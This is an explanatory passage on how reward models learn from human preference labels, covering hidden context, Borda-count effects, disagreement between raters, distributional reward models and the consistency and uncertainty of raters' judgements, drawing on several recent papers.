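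A more direct method is to rank the improvements themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues do this without asking raters anything extra. They sort comparisons by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and train the model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices. They rank comparisons only within similar groups, such as those from one rater, because some people are slower than others. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. For language models, they used agreement between raters as the signal instead. Both signals would again make the spelling mistake look more important than it is, because people spot an obvious typo quickly and agree about it.

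Raters could instead see two improvements side by side and say which matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, these rankings can determine all the scores up to a choice of zero and unit. This requires a large set of improvements of many different sizes. Whitfill and Slocum's example has only three prompts, and raters would rank the medical correction first whether it was worth 100 or 0.3. At 0.3, however, the two stylistic improvements together would outweigh it. A developer would also have to ask whether the medical correction matters more than the other two improvements combined.

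## Conditions, exceptions and differences between raters

The rater in the painkiller example chose answer A, which gives the maximum dose, but would have chosen B, which refers the user to a pharmacist, if the user had sounded suicidal. A careful rater might also make an exception if the user seemed to be a child. The prompt doesn't mention age, so a rater who pictures an adult picks A. The label doesn't record the exception, so the preference for A looks unconditional.

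Training then raises A's score for that prompt and, usually, the scores of direct answers to related questions. If a later user says they are nine years old, the model will give a direct answer a lower score only if other labels covered children. Developers can teach it this exception by collecting labels for prompts that state an age. But the original prompt still doesn't give the user's age, and the best reply to it may be one the rater never saw, such as asking who will take the drug.

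### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. Write z for the hidden context and u(A, z) for the value of answer A in that context. If raters always pick the answer with the higher value, and there are no ties, then

> P(A over B) = the probability, over all contexts z, that u(A, z) > u(B, z)

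The formula is the same whether z stands for a circumstance or a person. Suppose all raters agree that an adult should get the dose and a child should not, but 60% of them picture an adult and 40% a child. Or suppose they all picture an adult, but 60% think an assistant should state doses and 40% think it should not. Answer A beats B 60% of the time in both cases, so a reward model learns the same scores from either set of labels.

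The right response depends on why raters disagree. If they disagree only because they picture different users, the assistant can ask for the user's age. If they disagree about whether assistants should state doses at all, knowing the age doesn't help, and the developer has to side with one group, find a compromise or adapt the assistant to each user.

Developers can create hidden context when they combine data. HH-RLHF, for example, combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with others they made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input indicating which objective applied. Even random error, such as the noise in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, counts as hidden context.

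### Why training follows the Borda count

A reward model has to combine all the hidden contexts into one score per answer. When raters compare every pair of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their total wins, known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds when hidden context affects the labels, assuming unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

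Training stops changing A's score when the model predicts the right total number of wins for A:

> sum over every other answer X of [predicted P(A over X) − actual P(A over X)] = 0

Suppose A scores above C. The model then predicts that A beats any third answer more often than C does, and beats C more than half the time. A therefore has more predicted wins than C, and since predicted and actual totals match, it also has more actual wins. By the same argument, an answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. A penalty on large scores doesn't change the order.

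For example, suppose answer C is now the question "Who will take it?", and 60% of raters rank the answers A, C, B while 40% rank them B, C, A. A first choice is worth 1 to a rater, a second choice 0.9 and a third choice 0. Borda points are again two for a first choice and one for a second.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
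| A: give the dose | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: decline | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: ask who will take it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A wins the Borda count, although C has by far the highest average value. A's fitted Bradley-Terry score is only 0.27 higher than C's, but RLHF can magnify a small gap. If the starting model was equally likely to give any of the three answers and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 93% of the time, and the average value of its answers is 0.62.

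A majority vote ignores strength of preference too, and would also pick A, which beats both other answers by 60% to 40%.

Borda can also misrank answers when every majority agrees with the average values. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. But B wins an average of 1.3 of its two comparisons per rater, against 1.2 for A, so B gets the highest Borda score.

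### When the Borda count is a reasonable choice

Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda and average value give the same order if the context adds independent noise to each answer's value, with the same distribution for every answer and a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting these conditions. The painkiller example does not, because the context changes the value of A from 1 to 0 while C stays at 0.9.

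The Borda count replaces an answer's value in each context with its percentile among the possible answers and averages the percentiles. An answer that would be disastrous for someone therefore counts the same as one that is merely their last choice. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, likewise finds that when raters differ, standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

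Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly benefits most users, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

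Ignoring extreme values can be an advantage, though. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, an assistant that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging people's values also requires a common scale, which is hard to establish.

Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the painkiller example, the 40% who want the assistant to decline end up with A, which is worth nothing to them. If they claimed to prefer C to B, C would get 1.4 points and win, and they would get an answer worth 0.9 to them. Dai and Fleisig (*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, 2024) consider such tactics less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores instead of a single winner.

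The comparison with voting has limits. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible answers. A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. The Borda theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and a real reward model may depart from it when generalising from limited data.

### The effect of which answers raters see

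An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are ranked, so adding one answer can reverse the order of two others, as in the 51/51/99 example. Suppose the developer adds a clumsier version of "Who will take it?" and every rater ranks it just below C. A first choice now earns three points. A averages 1.8 points and C averages 2.0, so C overtakes A and wins.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the outcome of DPO also depends on how often each rival answer appears in the data. With unlimited labels, DPO raises probability most, relative to the starting model, for the answers with the highest Borda counts, and those counts depend on how often each rival appears.

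Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center to see how much this could matter. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated the value of each of the four options to Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was no group's favourite. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Shifting a fifth of the comparisons towards different rivals changed the Borda winner.

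Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 survey questions (about 20%) and the top choice for 136 (about 9%). This evidence is limited because it uses survey options rather than chatbot answers, and the values came from a model of how people choose.

Another of their examples concerns the length of summaries. A third of raters value long summaries at 4, another third value short ones at 4, and everyone values medium ones at 1. Raters value everything else at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO ranks medium ones first because they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time. Borda therefore picks a compromise that nobody values much, whereas in the painkiller example it passed over one that everyone valued highly.

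Shirali and colleagues prefer to maximise average value, but acknowledge that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question. For example, a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

### Why single comparisons cannot reveal groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that it can be impossible to identify groups of raters from their labels when each rater supplies only one binary label, however many raters there are.

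The proof assumes a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If someone in one half chooses the first answer with probability p, someone in the other half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50% for any pair of answers. The two halves might disagree about whether answers should be formal or casual, or about whether they should be long or short. In either case, every comparison would split evenly, as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

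Asking raters to choose among three answers can reveal opposing preferences that cancel out in pairwise labels. Suppose a long answer has length +1, a medium one 0 and a short one −1. Each rater scores an answer by multiplying its length by a personal weight, which is 3 for half the raters and −3 for the other half. The chance of choosing an answer is proportional to exp(score), which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to three options.

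| Choice | Half want long answers, half short | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 50% | 50% |
| Medium over short | 50% | 50% |
| Long over short | 50% | 50% |
| Long as favourite of three | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Medium as favourite of three | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| Short as favourite of three | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Hardly anyone in the divided population picks the medium answer, so the two populations no longer look alike. A choice among three answers distinguishes them because it links comparisons made by the same person. Someone who picks the long answer prefers it to both of the others.

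For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It shows that if unlimited raters each make one choice among at least three options, those choices are enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that each rater's score be a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that raters' tastes not affect which answers they see. Reward models built on neural networks don't obviously meet the first condition.

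The rankings that OpenAI's contractors made contained this kind of link, but splitting them into pairs removed it from the reward model's loss.

Despite the impossibility result, binary labels can reveal groups under some conditions. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a population consists of exactly two groups, and each follows a Bradley-Terry model, the groups can be recovered except in rare special cases, such as two groups of equal size with opposite tastes. The developer would still have to know that there were only two groups, and a population close to a special case would probably require very many labels.

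Chidambaram and colleagues tested choices among three options on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. An algorithm estimated how likely each rater was to belong to each personality group, used those estimates to train a separate language model for each group, and repeated both steps. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained on large amounts of data with each rater's true group known reached 71–77%, so three-way choices recovered only a small part of the missing information.

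### Several labels from the same rater

Developers can also record which labels came from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses repeated labels to separate lasting differences between raters from changes in one rater's answers when they repeat the task.

An 80% majority for answer A could come from raters who each choose A 80% of the time, or from a group in which 80% always choose A and 20% never do. In both cases, two labels from different raters disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. Two labels from the same rater also disagree 32% of the time in the first case, but never in the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the different-rater and same-rater disagreement rates measures the lasting differences between raters.

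The test assumes that raters judge afresh the second time instead of remembering their earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues tried it only on synthetic data. The test also doesn't fully separate differences between raters from differences in the circumstances they imagine. A rater who pictures an adult one day and a child the next will seem to waver. If one rater always pictures an adult and another always pictures a child, they will seem to hold different opinions.

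Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much the gap between two answers' scores varies from person to person. They use this estimate to correct DPO. In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved the trained model towards the answers with the highest average value.

They also describe a more exact method for developers who can get a label from every group on every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose the score gap between A and B is 2 for one group and −1 for another. If both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are exp(2) × exp(−1) = exp(1). The logarithm of these odds is 1, and dividing it by the number of groups gives the average gap, 0.5.

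In an experiment with HH-RLHF prompts and three simulated groups that preferred different lengths, reward models trained this way agreed with the average value in 93.9% of test cases, up from 89.6%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew each group's label until all three agreed, and real groups with firm, opposite views might never agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no direct method of this kind can use the pairs on which groups disagree and still guarantee finding the best model. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which takes more compute and requires knowing the groups.

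### Reward models that give a range of scores

When developers can't identify the hidden context, they may still be able to detect that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts choices with the formula

> P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

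where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range is supposed to reflect hidden context, not a shortage of data.

A developer can then choose cautiously by ranking answers on a very low score from each answer's range instead of on its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 187 pairs. The cautious versions used the score that an answer would fall below only 1% of the time.

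| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

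The improvement came from the cautious choice. Without it, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model trained on the same labels. The researchers did not train a language model with any of these models, so the experiment measured only how they scored existing answers.

The researchers had to make the hidden context stronger than in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. The results show that the method can work when two objectives conflict strongly, but a subtler conflict might be harder to detect.

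In the version with a mean and deviation, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for both together. One would expect this drop if mixing objectives creates hidden context. But in the version with ten scores, the text explained only 53% of the variation for harmlessness labels alone, so a low figure is hard to interpret without a comparison.

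A distributional model may also assign the uncertainty to the wrong answer. In the painkiller example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, A to C, and C to B. Both of these sets of scores reproduce all three percentages almost exactly:

| Answer | First fit: mean and deviation | Second fit: mean and deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A: give the dose | 25.7 and 100 | 0.36 and 1 |
| B: decline | 0 and 1 | −25.3 and 100 |
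| C: ask who will take it | 0.36 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

A cautious developer would choose C under the first fit and A under the second. Comparisons with more answers can narrow the possible fits. In a synthetic test with a range of answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues' models correctly gave high variance to the answers whose value depended on hidden context. But the formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it can't represent that A is best for exactly the people for whom B is worst.

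### Adding the missing context

A more direct fix is to give the reward model the context. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort labels into groups that reflect different values. They form the groups by clustering raters' written reasons, or by using an existing list of human values or raters' backgrounds, such as age or ethnicity. Each group has its own list of numbers, which the model adds to its numerical representation of the text before computing a score. For pairwise labels, the model also learns how strongly a given score gap affects choices in each group.

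Parappan and Henao report that their method predicts more accurately than earlier methods and is better calibrated within each group. A model is well calibrated if, when it predicts an 80% chance of some label, raters give that label about 80% of the time.

The method that uses written reasons is tested with information that an assistant would lack. To predict a rater's label, the model first uses the rater's written reason for that label to find the right group. An assistant answering a new user has no such reason, so someone must still decide which group's values apply. Grouping people by background avoids this problem, but people of the same age or ethnicity often disagree. Parappan and Henao acknowledge that such groups are only proxies for values.

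Developers can add a missing circumstance, such as the user's age, to the prompt, but the number of versions of the prompt grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so developers need some way to learn which conditions matter, such as asking people.

### Conditions in people's own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what people say when they can describe their wishes freely. It uses 1,500 statements from PRISM, the survey that also supplied principles for Grounded Constitutional AI. The respondents came from 75 countries and each wrote about 40 words on how an AI model should behave.

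The researchers analysed the statements by qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of text so that they can be compared and counted. One person coded every statement using an adapted list of human values, marking whether the respondent wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed views. A second person independently coded 10% of the statements. The two coders' agreement was only moderate (0.49, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

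Some respondents attached conditions to their wishes. One wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another wanted no aggressive language unless a user expressly asked for it. Others wanted content to be age-appropriate if children might see it. Some rules, such as never refusing to discuss a topic, had no exceptions. A respondent who wants a plain style by default and a human one on request would choose the plain answer to an ordinary prompt, and the label would omit the exception.

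Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many statements distinguished default behaviour from behaviour on request. The survey question invited respondents to describe how AI should adapt to different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling, so they may have mentioned conditions more often than they otherwise would.

Truthfulness was the most common wish, in 49% of statements, and no other value reached 25%. But respondents meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let users decide. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to science or to processes such as peer review. Some wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. Many also wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure. Two raters who both value truth could therefore choose different answers to a question on a disputed subject, one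 preferring a summary of the different opinions and the other the expert view, and what each means by truth would be part of the hidden context.

Respondents disagreed more openly about whether AI should behave like a person. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 57% wanted human-like behaviour, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed views. Some wanted warmth and emotional support, while others found a human manner creepy or worried that AI might replace human relationships. A single reward model would reward the same manner for everyone, unless the prompt gave some sign of what the user wanted.

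The statements are limited evidence of what people want. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind in a short survey, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, with few from Africa, Asia or South America.

People's choices may also differ from their stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations. The AI made factual claims in 12, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. A label would record this as a preference for the less accurate answer, although the user may not have noticed the errors.

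Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons cannot capture distinctions between default and requested behaviour. They inferred this from the statements without training a reward model, and it is too strong as a general claim. If some prompts ask for a human-like manner and others don't, a reward model trained on labels for both kinds can learn to treat them differently. The inference is more convincing for conditions that no prompt mentions, and for groups that want different things from the same prompt.

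A researcher could test whether preference labels capture exceptions by training a reward model on the comparisons from PRISM, then giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in a condition respondents named. If the model's highest-scoring answer changed with the condition, the labels would have captured the exception.

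## How sure the rater was

The painkiller rater chose answer A but wasn't certain that its dose was right for a frail 80-year-old. The label has no field for this doubt. The rater could resolve it by looking up the dose, but raters can also be unsure in ways that no fact would settle.

### Four states behind one choice

A rater who has to pick A or B may be in any of these states:

| State | What the rater might think |
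|---|---|
| Confident preference | "A is better, and I'd say the same tomorrow." |
| Indifference | "Either would do." |
| Inability to weigh | "A is more useful and B is safer. I can't say which matters more." |
| No opinion | "I've never thought about whether an assistant should give doses." |

A rater who picks answer A may be indifferent between the two answers, unable to weigh the considerations, or without an opinion. The label is the same in each case, but the cases call for different responses. If raters are indifferent, the developer can use either answer. If they can't weigh the considerations, the question needs more thought. If they have no opinion, their labels shouldn't count as evidence of what people want.

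*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference from conflict because indifference shows where a decision rule could change without anyone minding, while conflict shows which decisions are morally difficult. In one interview, a participant considering what ten more years with a parent would mean to a child said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice would have recorded this as an ordinary preference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that people may also hesitate because both options are attractive or neither is good enough.

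Slightly improving one answer can help show whether a rater finds two answers equally good or can't weigh them against each other. If the rater finds A and B equally good, correcting a typo in A should make them prefer A. A rater who can't weigh usefulness against safety probably still won't be able to choose after the correction.

### What a split vote can mean

A 50–50 split on the painkiller question can come from raters who firmly disagree or from raters who all pick at random. If the same people answered again a week later, the raters with firm views would all repeat their choices, but only about half of those picking at random would.

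Researchers sometimes infer from split votes that raters were unsure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and any two agreed on 71.4% on average. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases.

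A model can match experts' labels more often than the experts agree with each other. If four in five experts prefer A, two randomly chosen experts agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches 80% of their labels. A two-to-one vote also doesn't show that any expert found the case ambiguous, since all three may have felt sure.

### Answers from people without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They start from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers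 non-attitudes and distinguish them from three other kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, where people scored answers on a 100-point scale. Each row shows one person's scores for the same answer on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What happened | Example and scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
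| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a political claim about insurrection: 63, 85 | Use it for training |

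They accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They also accept that a constructed preference carries some information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

This table has no row for indifference. An indifferent rater who must choose may pick A today and B tomorrow, just like a rater with no opinion. But the indifferent rater does have an opinion, that either would do, and excluding their labels would discard it.

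### Testing whether an answer is stable

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- Ask the same question again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Reverse the order of the two answers. A changed choice suggests haste or a habit of picking one side.
- Ask several questions about the same value and check whether the answers fit together.

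For pairwise labels, the first test measures how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair twice. A rater who picks at random will do so about half the time.

A preference can pass the tests without being the one the developer wanted to measure. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning consistently. A rater who always chooses the longer answer without reading either can also be consistent.

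Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57% of these cases, not of all ratings), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content were classified as non-attitudes. They take this as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their criteria, which included whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

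In a wider count, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) had conflicting scores. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and a rater may have good reason to score different answers differently.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

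Large differences were much rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%) than for the reactor prompts (24.2%) or two questions about reverse-engineering an app (22.2%). The wording may not have caused all of these differences, because people's two scores might have differed as much if they had rated one version twice. The two app questions had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, so neither wording consistently seemed more harmful. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need to repeat some prompts unchanged.

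### The 18.6% of verdicts that flipped

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently in this analysis, without repeating or rewording anything.

The researchers first sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variation in the person's scores by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. They counted scores as consistent if this ratio was well below 1, and took a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

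But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater gives 10 to three privacy prompts they judge harmless and 90 to three they judge dangerous. If their scores on other themes are equally spread out, the ratio will be about 1, even if they would give the same six scores next week. Raters may therefore do worse on this measure because they noticed differences between prompts.

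The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it combines the 17 and the 11, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11% of them. A fair comparison would also remove a random half of the raters, since that could flip some verdicts too.

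The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores a whole theme near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

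### Repeating a pairwise comparison

These results come from ratings, and ratings can change when preferences don't. A rater who scores A at 87 and B at 60 one day, then 54 and 40 the next, has been very inconsistent but has preferred A both times. If the scores start at 71 and 70, though, a tiny shift can reverse the choice. The method of asking raters again also works for comparisons, but the finding that inconsistent raters are more permissive doesn't carry over directly, because a comparison doesn't record how harmful a rater finds both answers.

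*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test of pairwise choices. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
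|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The participants judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. They still failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since the numbers are small. Ten people supplied all 75 comparisons, so one or two unusually changeable participants could also have affected the result.

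The overall figure doesn't show how doubt was distributed. If nobody switched to "about the same" on the repeat, at least two explanations give exactly 68%:

> 36% firm choices and 64% coin tosses: 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68
>
> Every choice 80% reliable: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The first population contains many non-attitudes and the second contains none. Asking a third time wouldn't tell them apart, because all three choices would match 52% of the time in both. Asking a fourth time could, because the choices would split evenly between A and B for 24% of pairs in the first population and 15% in the second.

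Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers used only the 291 "much better" pairs for their reward model. This gives a cleaner signal, but the test then barely measures how the model handles close calls.

People can be more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. The paper reports high consistency when raters saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order.

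Unreliable labels can weaken a reward model without obviously lowering its accuracy. Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a small model, while halving the gap in a larger model required reversing about 33%. But reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

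It also mattered which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed the small model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. Raters are probably least sure about close pairs. But raters who guess will still get about half of them right, so their uncertainty should affect the model less than reversing all of their labels.

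### Changes of mind

A developer who filters out inconsistent raters may also remove people who changed their minds for good reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people who took part in at least three sessions within two weeks. In each session, they made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy, number of dependants and time on the waiting list. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

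On average, people went against their own usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time, so 20% is more than half the rate expected by chance. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when they found the choice harder or took more features into account, and slightly less so when they took longer to decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of kidney choices, also found that models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions.

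A filter would therefore remove careless raters, but it would also tend to remove people who considered more features, and the comparisons that most needed their judgement. The raters who remained would be easier to predict, but they wouldn't necessarily have better judgement. Keswani and colleagues found that a model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

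The timing of the changes can help to distinguish a change of mind from noise. Suppose two people see the same comparison twice in each of three sessions:

| Person | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A | A, A | B, B |
| Second | A, B | A, A | B, A |

Both raters chose A four times out of six, so they get the same stability score. But the first was consistent within every session and then switched, while the second wavered within sessions. A developer who wants the first rater's current view should use that rater's last session rather than exclude them.

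Even a lasting switch may not be legitimate. Keswani and colleagues found that many people relied on fewer features over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. The choices look the same in both cases, and the researchers conclude that telling them apart would require knowing people's reasons. This is a strong argument against removing every inconsistent rater, but not against discounting one who answers easy questions at random.

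### What reading behaviour reveals

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked for signs of doubt in how people read. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, with three raters for each pair. The text was blurred, and raters had to move the mouse over it to read it, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long.

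Raters reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%, so rereading may often have been a final check. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed.

Raters who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often before deciding (2.56 times against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). These differences are statistically significant but far too small to identify a doubtful label. The difference in the number of moves is about a seventh of the standard deviation across trials.

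The study compared reading behaviour with agreement between raters, which is not the same as confidence, since two people with firm, opposite views will disagree however they read. de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, but their own results link rereading with higher agreement. Back-and-forth reading is a more plausible sign of doubt, though a careful rater might do it too.

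Their data also show that raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially those they rejected. A rater may therefore feel sure that A is better without having read a warning at the end of B.

### Ways to record doubt

The simplest way to record how sure a rater was is to allow ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs with ties allowed. In 63% of the cases where two raters differed, one chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about how large a difference must be to count.

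A tie doesn't always mean the rater was unsure, though. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people declared a tie in 94.6% of comparisons on safety and 13.8% on overall quality. Most of the safety ties probably meant that both answers were safe. On overall quality, the rate ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. The answers may have been closer in quality in Urdu, or the raters may have used the tie option differently.

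Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. In surveys, adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. Raters paid by the item may use the option to skip hard questions, but if many raters choose it for the same pair, the question itself may be unclear.

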